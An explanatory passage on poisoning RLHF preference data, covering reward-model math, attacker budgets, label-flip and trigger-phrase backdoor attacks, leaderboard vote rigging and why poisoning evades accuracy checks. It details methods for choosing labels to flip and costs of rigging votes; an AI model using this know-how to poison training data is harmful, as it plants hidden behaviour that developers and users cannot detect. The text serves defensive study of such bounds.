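# Poisoned preference data and reward models: bounding how far an attacker can steer a learned reward

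## How comparisons become a reward, and what a bound would limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, usually a language model, on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer first trains a language model to follow instructions, then collects comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and finally adjusts the language model so that its responses score highly.

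The judgments are training data, so an attacker who controls some of the comparisons can change which responses the reward model scores highly, and therefore what the finished language model tends to write. Researchers call this preference poisoning. A developer who cannot vouch for every comparison would like a bound, which is a guarantee that an attacker who controls a given number of comparisons can change the result by no more than a given amount. What such a guarantee could cover depends on how training converts labels into a score.

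### From a label to a score

A preference comparison is a record of one prompt, two responses to it and a label that marks the better response. The annotator usually reads the responses side by side and picks a point on a scale, such as one running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Developers commonly reduce the answer to a single bit, A or B, before training the reward model, which discards much of this detail. The label is also only relative, so a response can be marked as better even when both are wrong.

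The judge is often another language model. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a feedback model receives a prompt, two responses and some written principles, and picks the response that fits the principles better. Lambert puts the price of a human label at a dollar or more and an AI label at less than a cent. He adds that, as a rule of thumb, human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. An attacker who bribes annotators gets only a few labels at a time, but one who can sway a single AI judge may sway every label it produces.

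The usual route from labels to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about choice that dates from 1952. It gives each response a positive strength p and supposes that a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a reward r turns this into

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m = r(A) − r(B).

The difference m is the reward margin, and it equals the log-odds of preferring A. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change any of the probabilities. So a reward of 5, or a bound on the reward of a single response, has no meaning until we choose a zero point.

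In practice the reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per response. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. That is the same as minimising the average, over all comparisons, of

log(1 + e^(−m)),

where m is now the margin of the recorded winner over the recorded loser. This is the logistic loss, familiar from statistical models of yes-or-no outcomes.

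Suppose the reward model scores response A at 2 and response B at 1. The margin is 1, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. If the label is A, the loss is 0.31 and its slope with respect to the margin is −0.27. Training moves against the slope, so it widens the margin, but only a little because the model already gave that label a high probability. If an attacker reverses only the label, the loss becomes 1.31 and the slope becomes +0.73. Training then narrows the margin, lowering A's reward relative to B's, and the slope is 2.7 times as steep as with the original label.

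The two slopes differ by exactly 1, as they would at any other margin. In a linear reward model, which computes a reward as a weighted sum of a response's features, flipping a label therefore shifts the gradient of the loss by the feature difference, a fixed vector equal to the features of one response minus those of the other. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove an identity of this kind for one form of preference training and extend it to linear rewards. This lets a defender calculate, before training begins, how much each label would shift the gradient if someone flipped it.

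How far training pulls the two scores apart depends on the other labels. If 100 people judged the same pair and the model could fit that pair freely, training would make the predicted share match the observed one. A split of 73 to 27 in favor of A gives a margin of 0.99. Flipping ten of A's labels makes the split 63 to 37 and reduces the margin to 0.53, and flipping 24 gives B the higher score. Real datasets seldom have a hundred labels for one pair, though, and a reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt. A flipped label therefore also moves the scores of similar responses, so the damage can spread well beyond the comparisons that the attacker changed.

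### From a score to behaviour

The reward model then serves to train the policy, which is the language model that people will actually use. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. With nothing to hold it back, this process would favour whatever odd text happens to score best, so the objective subtracts a penalty for leaving the starting point:

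average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance. Lambert derives the best possible policy under this objective, in which the probability of each response is proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(r/β). An attack that changes the margin between two responses by d therefore multiplies the odds between them by e^(d/β). When β is small, even small errors in the reward can change the policy a lot.

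Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Solving the formula above for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response divided by the starting model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the rewards of two responses to the same prompt are subtracted. Substituting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss in terms of the policy's own probabilities. DPO therefore still learns a reward implicitly, and a flipped label shifts it in the same direction as it would shift a separate reward model's scores, but an auditor has no such scores to examine before the policy is trained.

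### What an attacker changes, wants and knows

In a hypothetical dataset, 500 annotators each label 200 comparisons, for a total of 100,000. An attacker who controls five of the annotators controls 1,000 comparisons, or 1% of the dataset.

The most limited attack is a label flip, which reverses which response a record marks as better and leaves the texts unchanged. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies this attack on reward models and lists ways to carry it out, including fake accounts, malware on annotators' devices and bribery. It assumes the attacker cannot change the texts because the developer normally fixes them in advance.

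An injection adds comparisons that the attacker wrote or chose. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) analyse a strong version, in which the attacker can find a pair of responses with any feature difference they want. One injected comparison can have less effect than one flipped label. At a margin of 1, adding a label for B changes the slope by 0.73, while flipping a label to B changes it by 1 because the flip also removes an honest label. But an attacker who chooses the texts can target the change much more precisely.

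In a replacement attack, the attacker swaps whole honest records for crafted ones. A flip is a special case of replacement, so a bound that holds for 1,000 replacements also holds for 1,000 flips, but a bound proved only for flips does not cover replacement. A thousand flips or replacements leave the dataset at 100,000 records, while a thousand injections increase it to 101,000, so "1% poisoned" can mean slightly different things depending on the attack.

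A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a chosen trigger. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the phrase "I need an honest answer, no games" as a trigger and swapped the preferred and rejected responses in comparisons whose prompts contained it. Ordinary test prompts do not contain the phrase, so good average accuracy is weak evidence that there is no backdoor.

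Attackers also have different goals. Promotion means raising a target response above its rivals, which Wu and colleagues formalise as the chance that the target scores at least as high as an outcome drawn at random. Demotion is the opposite, and their examples include a firm that pushes down a competitor's product and someone who wants a chatbot to withhold vaccine information. The attacker in Nika and colleagues tries to force a whole policy, so that the trained model's response probabilities lie within a small distance of a target policy chosen beforehand. In earlier work on flipped labels, the attacker usually just wants to reduce accuracy. This goal seems the least attractive to a careful attacker, since a reward model that predicts fresh labels badly will eventually draw attention.

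Papers differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. Wu and colleagues separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the data: a white-box attacker knows the reward model's architecture or the entire dataset, while a black-box attacker lacks the architecture or sees only part of the data. Nika and colleagues assume full knowledge. A bound should probably assume the same, because a guarantee that relies on the attacker's ignorance fails once the dataset leaks. The defender knows rather little. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes that the defender sees a possibly corrupt dataset and knows an upper limit on the number of flipped labels, but does not know which labels are false and has no clean data to check them against.

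### Why a false preference can pass for an honest one

A preference label is hard to check because it reports someone's judgment, and honest judgments conflict. A developer who suspects a wrong label on an animal photograph can look at the photograph. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) noted that its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, and that low agreement made quality control harder for the company that supplied the labels. Better recruitment and instructions reduce this disagreement but don't eliminate it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that its labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, even though they had been screened and had their questions answered in a shared chat room. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers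 on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%.

People do not fully agree with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated comparisons with the same participants after three days, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. That figure is rough because there were only ten participants, though nothing in the larger studies suggests it is unusual.

Disagreement at these rates makes malicious labels much harder to detect. If two annotators agree 73% of the time and every comparison is equally contested, each label goes against the majority view about 16% of the time. The invented dataset would then contain about 16,000 honest dissenting labels alongside the 1,000 malicious ones.

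Annotators also disagree mostly for reasons other than carelessness, which a developer might hope to reduce through training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets that kept every annotator's answer and found diverging preferences in over 30% of examples. Factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt influenced more than three quarters of the disagreements. Agreement among trusted people is also an imperfect standard. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined comparisons where two experts agreed with each other and two crowd workers agreed with each other, and found that the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Deleting every label that contradicts the experts would therefore remove many sincere opinions, and it may not improve the model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, dropping the workers with poorer agreement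 did not help.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves part of this difficulty for anonymous labels that allow only A or B. An even split could come from people who all choose at random, from two camps with firm and opposite tastes, or from people who have no preference but are required to answer. No test on such labels can distinguish these cases. Asking the same annotator twice reveals firm tastes, and letting people abstain reveals missing preferences. The proof does not cover attackers, but a bribed annotator who always favours one kind of answer produces the same record as someone who sincerely likes it. Asking again would confirm the preference without revealing the motive.

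### Four things a victim might bound

If nobody can reliably identify the false labels, the remaining option is to limit the effect they can have, whichever labels are false. A limit could apply to any of four quantities, and limiting one does not automatically limit the others.

Parameter movement is the most convenient quantity to analyze mathematically. In a linear reward model, a bound on it also limits how far the scores can move. If the parameter vector moves by at most 0.3 and every response's feature vector has length at most 1, then the difference between two feature vectors has length at most 2, so no reward margin moves by more than 0.6. In a neural network, parameter movement and score movement are much less closely related. For example, reordering the hidden units can change the parameters a great deal without changing the scores.

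The change in a reward margin concerns two particular responses. It is useful when the size of a preference matters, such as whether a harmful answer still scores far below a safe one or only slightly below.

A developer who uses the reward model only to pick the better of two candidates needs only the sign of the margin, which determines the winner. If the clean margin in favor of A is 1 and an attack can move it by at most 0.6, A still wins. A guarantee that A still wins is weaker than this bound, because it allows the margin to fall from 1 to 0.01, but it is enough for this developer. Such a guarantee can take the form of a certificate, which is a proof that, for a given trained system, no attack within a stated budget can change a stated output.

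The policy's behaviour is what users see, and it is the hardest of the four to bound. Policies produce responses that nobody compared, and training on the reward favours those that the reward model overrates. Even for two fixed responses, a small shift in the margin can have a large effect. Under the formula for the best policy, a shift of 0.6 multiplies the odds between them by 1.8 when β is 1, and by about 400 when β is 0.1.

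In their work on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues give separate bounds for the gradient, the parameters and the policy. They measure each against what standard DPO would have learned from the full clean dataset, so the bounds include the harm done by the defence itself, which discards or downweights data even without an attack. Moving from the gradient bound to the parameter bound requires an extra assumption, that training stays inside a bounded region around its starting point.

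### Measured attacks and proven limits

A successful attack in an experiment sets a lower limit on how far an attacker can steer the reward. Wu and colleagues got a target response to win almost every time by flipping 0.3% of the labels in a safety dataset, so any valid bound for that system at that budget must allow for that result. A failed attack doesn't set an upper limit, because a better attack may exist. For example, Sanderson and colleagues found that corrupting 5% of the reward model's comparisons achieved little on its own, but similar corruption worked once the attacker had also poisoned the earlier data that taught the model to follow instructions.

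Setting an upper limit on steering requires a proof that covers every attack within the budget, including attacks nobody has thought of. Such proofs tend to overstate what an attacker can do. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes its certificates as "inherently conservative" and expects the defence to do much better against practical attackers than the worst case suggests. In one of its tests, training separate models on parts of the data and letting them vote cut an attack's success from 48.9% to 5.7%. The paper calls its guarantees lower bounds because they concern how much poisoning the system withstands, but they also place an upper limit on steering. The true worst case lies between the best attack found so far and the proven limit, and the gap can be large.

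Some upper bounds also depend on approximations. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) derived a bound on the worst-case error that any attack of a given size could cause, but it holds only if the approximations behind it do, so those assumptions are worth checking before relying on the number.

Every bound must assume an attack budget, K, which is the largest number of comparisons or annotators that the defender supposes the attacker controls. Without this limit, an attacker could flip all 100,000 labels and turn a fitted linear reward into its exact negative. No training method could distinguish that dataset from an honest one collected from people with the opposite tastes. A bound should therefore include the budget, as in "flipping any 1,000 of the 100,000 labels moves this margin by at most 0.6." Someone can check that claim, but it no longer applies if the attacker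 flips more than 1,000 labels.

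## Counting the comparisons an attacker could control

To set K, a developer has to work out how false labels could get into the dataset and how many could arrive by each route. When labels come from separate people or accounts, K is the number the attacker controls times the number of comparisons each contributes. When every label passes through one point, such as a training platform or an AI judge, an attacker who controls that point controls all the labels. A developer who both hires annotators and trains on user feedback has to add the counts for the two routes.

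### Hired annotators and fake accounts

Besides using fake accounts, malware and bribery, attackers can sign up as annotators through a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, or get a job with an outsourcing firm. Wu and colleagues argue that each route has a limit, such as the number of devices that malware reaches or the money available for bribes. They don't quantify any of these limits, so the developer has to estimate them.

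A few malicious annotators can make K large if the workforce is small. The open safety dataset that Wu and colleagues used has about 330,000 pairs from 70 annotators. If the annotators shared the work equally, each labeled about 4,700 pairs, and four malicious ones could poison nearly 6% of the dataset. A single annotator would control 1.4%, well above the 0.3% that was enough for the best attack on a 30,000-pair version of the data. But that attack could choose the most useful labels in the entire dataset, while an annotator can only falsify the comparisons they receive.

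In the hypothetical dataset, 500 annotators split 100,000 comparisons evenly, so an attacker who controls five annotators controls K = 1,000 comparisons. If 70 annotators had split the same comparisons, five of them would control about 7,100. When annotators label unequal numbers of comparisons, the worst-case K is the total labeled by the five busiest.

Annotators may also share an employer. If one agency supplied 100 of the 500 annotators, a dishonest supervisor there might be able to change 20,000 labels. A developer who counts only individuals would miss this.

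### Feedback from users

Some developers also train on users' ratings of a chatbot's answers, so an attacker may need only an ordinary account. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who can write prompts and rate responses but cannot write the responses. The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with either a true statement or a false one, then upvotes false replies and downvotes true ones.

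The main experiments trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 came from the attacker. Before training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it chose the claim in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had also put the question itself in the prompt.

Honest ratings did little to dilute the attack. With 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose a false financial headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% when there were no malicious ratings. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of malicious ratings rather than their share. They suspect that honest ratings on other subjects push the model in unrelated directions and so don't cancel the attack. This is compatible with the earlier example in which 100 people judged the same pair, because those honest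 labels did bear on the attacker's target. A developer who doubles the dataset with unrelated comparisons halves the attacker's share but may gain little protection. K is therefore worth stating both as a number and as a share of the comparisons on any topic an attacker might care about.

These results probably overstate what one user could do to a deployed chatbot. On open-ended questions about invented animals or fake news, the model mostly reverted to its original answers, and even 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000 produced the false content only 16% of the time. Insecure code was much easier to induce, appearing in 60% of answers after 200 malicious ratings. Most of the experiments also used a training method that learns from individually rated responses. The paper describes the results under DPO as comparable, but its DPO figure for two-option questions is only 11%.

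Training on a random sample of the feedback doesn't solve the problem either, since sampling reduces honest and malicious ratings alike. In *Sequential Manipulation against Rank Aggregation*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) analyse attackers who insert made-up comparisons during collection. They show that two standard sampling methods can produce a sample representative of the mixture of honest and malicious sources. They also assert, without giving figures, that checking where a comparison came from takes far more resources than making one up.

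### What a false vote costs

Public leaderboards offer some evidence about the price of controlling comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to these preference comparisons to estimate one rating per model, whereas a reward model scores individual responses.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives the cost of an attack that needs N actions, meaning votes or queries, as

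⌈N/m⌉ × price per account + N × price per action + one-time cost,

where m is the largest number of actions that one account can take and ⌈N/m⌉ is N/m rounded up. The one-time cost pays for a program that recognises which model wrote an answer, and the study puts it at $440. If the site had no protections, that would be almost the whole bill.

In simulations with real voting records, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes, while moving the lowest-ranked model up four places took only 381. But the site chooses the two models at random, so the attacker has to submit many queries before the target appears. The move from fifth to first took about 206,000 queries in total. If the site rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new recognition program for each one, at an estimated $2.20 per prompt. At that price, the same move would cost over $450,000.

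A better attack could be much cheaper. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, noticed that the site fits all the ratings together, so a vote between any two models can change the rank of a third. Their attacker therefore rigs every vote, whether or not the target model appears. In a simulation based on about 1.7 million real votes, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target by about ten places, compared with four for an attacker who waited for the target to appear. The attack still gained five places when the target never appeared. Their program for recognizing models also worked on prompts outside its training data, which undercuts the estimate of $2.20 per prompt. Any price for K assumes a particular method of attack, so a developer shouldn't treat it as a minimum.

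When the leaderboard study came out in January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its rankings. There is now a clear financial motive to do so, because some betting markets depend on Arena positions. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a company blog post, describes these markets but doesn't establish that anyone has rigged one. New models may be especially exposed, because a few hundred false votes could be a large share of the votes they have when first listed. Arena's policy, described in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, allows the site to list a public model once its rating stabilises, which takes at least 1,000 votes.

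Someone can also game a leaderboard without faking any votes. Digital Watch reported in *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* that Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 tuned to appeal to voters, which reached second place. Users found that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one they had voted for. A count of false votes would have missed this. Likewise, a K meant to cover injections has to include every comparison whose responses the attacker wrote, even if honest people labeled them.

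### Public files, training platforms and AI judges

A developer who downloads a public dataset inherits any false labels from its original annotators. Anyone who can edit the published file can change any record, so K could be the size of the entire dataset. Checking the file against a trusted checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, would reveal later edits but not labels that were already false when the checksum was calculated.

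An untrusted training platform also sees every record. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) built an attack in which the platform uses a classifier to find the customer's comparisons on a chosen topic, then flips the labels on between 25% and 100% of them. In their test, the platform worked against a customer who wanted to reduce hate speech. Flipping every relevant label reduced one reward model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. A customer might easily attribute drops of this size to noisy data. Here K is at least the number of comparisons on the topic. A platform that controls the training code could also ignore the labels and return any model, so a bound based on K wouldn't apply.

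If one compromised AI judge labeled all 100,000 comparisons, then K, the number of comparisons an attacker could control, is 100,000. Splitting the work equally among five judges reduces K to 20,000 for an attacker who controls one of them, but only if the judges are independent. Five copies of the same model with different instructions could all have the same hidden bias, and that bias may leave traces in the labels.

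### What collection rules change

Capping comparisons per annotator reduces K when the attacker controls a fixed number of people. If the cap in the hypothetical dataset fell from 200 to 50, five annotators could falsify only 250 comparisons, though the developer would need 2,000 annotators to finish the work. If the attacker can buy accounts, a lower cap only raises the price. Falsifying 1,000 comparisons would take 20 accounts instead of five, which at $10 each would cost $200 instead of $50.

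Caps therefore depend on identity checks, which make each extra account more expensive. The checks are little trouble for honest people because most already have a phone number or an email address. But they can change who takes part and how people behave, and they don't stop an attacker who pays real people to vote. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* acknowledges that keeping out an attacker with enough money to do this would be almost impossible.

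Random assignment leaves K unchanged but makes it harder to concentrate the attack. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons concern one medical treatment. If annotators choose their own tasks, five attackers could use all 1,000 of their labels to decide every comparison about that treatment. With random assignment, they would receive ten of those comparisons on average, and 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time. Their other 990 labels may still do harm, since a reward model uses the same parameters for every topic. The leaderboard attack by Min and colleagues worked through a similar connection.

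Gold questions are comparisons with known answers that the developer mixes in with the rest. They easily catch someone who reverses every label, but a more careful attacker is harder to catch. Suppose each annotator gets ten gold questions, honest people answer 5% of them wrongly, and a malicious annotator reverses a random tenth of their answers. The malicious annotator would get about 14% wrong. Dismissing everyone with two or more wrong answers would catch about two of the five attackers, along with about 43 of the 495 honest annotators. Gold questions therefore limit how many labels an attacker can falsify indiscriminately, but an attacker who lies only on contested comparisons would do as well on them as an honest person, because a gold question needs a clear answer.

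A signed provenance record attaches a digital signature to the prompt, responses, label and annotator's identity. If the developer checks the signatures immediately before training, they can detect any record altered by someone without access to the signing key. A bribed annotator can still sign a false label, and malware on the annotator's device may be able to do the same. After an attack, the developer can use the records to find everything that a compromised account supplied. The records also let the developer keep each annotator's labels within one partition of the data, which some certificates require.

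### Taking a majority of several votes

Wu and colleagues also recommend collecting many responses to each query and taking the majority. How well this works depends on how much honest people agree with each other.

Suppose honest annotators choose the usual answer with probability q, 1% of annotators are malicious and always choose the other answer, and the developer assigns annotators at random. With one label per comparison, the chance of a wrong outcome is

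e = 0.99 × (1 − q) + 0.01.

"Wrong" here just means contrary to the usual view. Without the attacker the chance would be 1 − q, so the attacker adds 0.01 × q. With three votes, the outcome is wrong if at least two votes are wrong, which has probability

3e² − 2e³.

At 95% agreement, e rises from 0.05 to 0.0595 and the share of wrong majorities rises from 0.73% to 1.02%. The attacker adds 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.95 with a single vote. At 70% agreement, e rises from 0.30 to 0.307 and the share of wrong majorities rises from 21.60% to 22.49%. The attacker adds 0.89 points, more than the 0.70 with a single vote.

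| Honest agreement | Votes per comparison | Wrong without attacker | Wrong with 1% malicious | Added by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 5.00% | 5.95% | 0.95 points |
| 95% | 3 | 0.73% | 1.02% | 0.29 points |
| 70% | 1 | 30.00% | 30.70% | 0.70 points |
| 70% | 3 | 21.60% | 22.49% | 0.89 points |
| 70% | 15 | 5.00% | 5.68% | 0.68 points |
| 70% | 29 | 1.17% | 1.46% | 0.29 points |

Using three votes instead of one triples the attacker's chance of being involved in a comparison, from about 1% to about 3%. But one malicious vote decides the result only if the two honest annotators disagree, which happens 9.5% of the time when agreement is 95% and 42% of the time when it is 70%. Below about 79% agreement, the extra opportunities outweigh this protection, and a majority of three increases the attacker's influence.

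Adding more votes per comparison eventually helps because close results become rarer, but the improvement is slow. At 70% agreement, each comparison needs 15 votes before the attacker adds less than with a single label. Getting down to the 0.29 points reached with three votes at 95% agreement takes 29 votes per comparison, or 2.9 million labels for 100,000 comparisons.

Three votes still reduce the total number of wrong outcomes at 70% agreement, from about 31% to 22%, so the advice is reasonable if the aim is cleaner data. But they protect less against poisoning than they appear to. Screened labelers each match the majority view about 84% of the time, by the earlier estimate. A majority of three then reduces what the attacker adds only from 0.84 to 0.69 percentage points, at three times the cost.

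The average also doesn't show how disagreement is concentrated in the most contested comparisons, where an attacker has the most to gain. Some preference data may contain many contested comparisons. Surge AI, which sells annotation and so has an interest in criticising public voting, disagreed with 52% of the 500 leaderboard votes it examined.

Majority voting also exaggerates preferences. If 70% of people prefer A, single labels imply a reward margin of 0.85, but 78.4% of three-person majorities would favor A, which implies a margin of 1.29. A developer can avoid this by training on all three labels separately, but then malicious labels are no longer outvoted, and the attacker again controls 1% of the training labels.

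If all three people who voted on a comparison chose the same response, no single voter could have changed the result. So a developer who is confident that each comparison had at most one malicious voter can exclude the unanimous ones when counting the outcomes an attacker could have decided. This would exclude about 86% of comparisons at 95% agreement, but only 37% at 70%.

### If K is too low

In the earlier example, 1,000 flipped labels could move a margin by at most 0.6, too little to overturn A's lead of 1 over B. But if the attacker controls nine annotators, K is 1,800. If the limit grows in proportion, the margin could move by up to 1.08 and B could win.

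The mistake would not show up in the calculation, and it might not show up in ordinary testing either. Wu and colleagues suggest that people may not distrust preference data even when accuracy falls by more than 10%, because they can attribute the drop to disagreement.

Choosing a huge K to be safe may make the bound too loose to rule anything out. The developer could instead calculate the largest K at which A still wins. In this example, that is about 1,660 labels, enough to cover eight malicious annotators but not nine. The developer would then have to judge whether anyone could recruit nine of the 500 annotators, and check separately that no agency, platform or AI judge could change more than 1,660 labels on its own.

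## Testing how far known attacks move a reward model

Once a developer has settled on K, they can carry out an attack themselves to see what an attacker with that budget might achieve. They copy the dataset, alter up to K comparisons using a published attack, retrain the reward model on the altered copy, and compare its scores with those of a model trained on the original data.

The result can be used to check any claimed bound. In the hypothetical dataset, the claim was that flipping any 1,000 of the 100,000 labels moves a certain margin by at most 0.6. If an attack with 1,000 flips moves that margin by 0.7, the claim is false, or it depends on an assumption that this model doesn't satisfy. If the best attack moves the margin by 0.2 and the proof is sound, the true worst case is between 0.2 and 0.6.

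### Choosing which labels to flip

Wu and colleagues ran the most thorough set of attacks on reward models, and they made both of the attacker's goals hard. The attacker had to promote the outcome that a clean reward model scored lowest in the whole dataset, or demote the one it scored highest. They compared two ways of using a limited number of flips.

The gradient-based method estimates how much each label affects the target's reward relative to the average reward of other outcomes. A label affects rewards only through the trained parameters, so the method calculates how those parameters would change if the label changed slightly. It treats labels as continuous numbers for this calculation, then flips the ones with the largest estimated effect. The attacker doesn't know the random parameters that training will start from, so the method averages its estimates over several starting points.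 The calculation involves a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it impractical for a large neural network unless the attacker first compresses the inputs or substitutes a smaller model.

The distance-based method is much simpler. To promote a target, the attacker finds the comparisons whose losing response is most similar to it and flips them, so that responses like the target start to win. To demote a target, the attacker flips comparisons whose winning response is similar to it. Similarity can be measured in the raw features, the reward model's internal representation or the scores. A dishonest annotator could do something like this by eye, without knowing anything about the model.

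### Results in four domains

Wu and colleagues tested the distance-based method on a chatbot safety dataset, simulated robots, Atari games and Amazon product reviews. They tested the gradient-based method on all of these except the chatbot dataset, because the reward model there was too large. The table gives results for the best promotion attack in each setting.

| Domain | Labels flipped | Success rate | Runs |
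|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safety | 0.3% | 100% | 1 |
| Product reviews, neural reward model | 1% | 60–70% | 5 |
| Product reviews, neural reward model | 5% | 100% | 5 |
| Product reviews, linear reward model | 10% | 100% | 5 |
| Simulated robot (Hopper) | 10% | about 90% | 5 |
| Simulated robots (Reacher, Walker) | 10% | just over 50% | 5 |
| Atari games | 5% | nearly 50% | 5 |

The success rate here is the share of other outcomes that the target matches or beats. A rate of 50% is still a large change, because it means the worst outcome in the dataset has risen to about the middle of the ranking.

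The chatbot result is the most striking and the least replicated. The dataset had 30,000 comparisons, so 0.3% is about 90 labels, and demotion reached 100% at the same budget. But training a 7-billion-parameter reward model took so much compute that Wu and colleagues did it only once per setting. None of the defenses they tried on this dataset had much effect.

They also trained a policy on the poisoned reward model, this time with a target chosen at random. Without an attack, the policy gave the target response less than 1% of the time. It did so 93% of the time after the attacker flipped 1% of the labels, 93.5% after 3% and 99% after 5%. Going from 1% to 3% added only half a percentage point, so the most informative attack sizes are probably below 1%, where they didn't test the policy.

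On the product reviews, the linear reward model needed twice as many flips as the neural one before the attack always succeeded. It was nearly as accurate on clean data, at 91.5% compared with 92.3%. A developer might reasonably accept that loss of accuracy for the extra resistance, although this result comes from one dataset and both models failed at 10%.

Which method worked better depended on the domain and the reward model. The gradient-based method usually did better on the simulated robots, while the distance-based method did much better on reviews with a neural reward model. With a linear model on the same reviews, the gradient-based method was slightly ahead. A developer who tried only one method would have underestimated the danger in some domains. Secrecy gave little protection. On the simulated robots, attackers who didn't know the model's architecture did about as well as those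 who did, and seeing only part of the data reduced success rather slowly.

### Why a few hundred labels can be enough

Most comparisons in a large dataset have little to do with any particular target. Wu and colleagues attribute the chatbot result mainly to the safety dataset's fairly limited set of prompts and responses. Many of those responses closely resemble the target, so flipping their labels is very effective.

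Suppose the target is a response recommending an unproven medical treatment, and 400 of the 100,000 comparisons in the hypothetical dataset include a response much like it. Honest annotators preferred the alternative in 320 of these and the target-like response in 80. If the reward model can fit these comparisons freely, the target's margin over the alternatives is

log(80 / 320) = −1.39.

An attacker now flips 300 of the 320 losses. The target-like responses have 380 wins and 20 losses, and the margin becomes

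log(380 / 20) = 2.94.

Those 300 labels are 0.3% of the dataset but 75% of the 400 comparisons relevant to the target. The attacker could have put the target narrowly ahead by flipping only 121. If they had flipped 300 labels at random, about one would have been among the 400 relevant comparisons, and the margin would have moved by about 0.01.

In a real reward model, the other 99,600 comparisons also affect the parameters that determine the target's score. This might help explain the weaker results on robots and Atari games, where the data came from recorded sequences of movements and may contain fewer near-copies of any one target to flip.

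The example also assumes that the attacker can choose any label in the dataset. With random assignment, five annotators would see only about four of the 400 relevant comparisons.

### Why overall accuracy barely moves

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy, which is how often it agrees with labels it wasn't trained on. Wu and colleagues used the same measure to judge whether an attack was stealthy. They didn't design their attacks to preserve accuracy, yet it fell only slightly in most settings, especially at small budgets.

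The medical example shows why. The attack changes the model's prediction for target-like responses from losing to winning, which cuts its accuracy on the relevant comparisons from 80% to 20%. But these comparisons are only 0.4% of the data, so overall accuracy falls by 0.4% of 60 points, or 0.24 points. With a test set of 2,000 comparisons and accuracy near 70%, chance typically moves measured accuracy by about one point. Detecting a drop of 0.24 points with reasonable confidence would take about 146,000 test comparisons, more than the entire training set.

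Accuracy on the relevant comparisons falls from 80% to 20%, so measuring it would reveal the attack. But a developer would first have to guess the target, and an ordinary test set of 2,000 comparisons would contain only about eight relevant ones.

Poisoned data can improve a model's test scores. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built poisoned datasets that raised benchmark scores in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario they tried. The backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new prompts containing the trigger. A developer who chose data by its effect on the benchmark would have had a reason to keep the poisoned data. These experiments trained models on example answers rather than comparisons, with one run each. When the same team tried DPO, benchmark scores still rose, but the backdoor worked at most 30% of the time. The models had learned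 the poisoned preferences, but these only partly affected their responses to new prompts.

### Longer answers, brand names and triggers

The effect of earlier attacks on language models depends on the attacker's goal. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RankPoison, an attack meant to make a chatbot write longer answers and so cost more to run. It starts with comparisons in which the shorter response won. It discards pairs that a clean reward model scores very differently on safety, then flips the labels on the remaining pairs with the largest difference in length.

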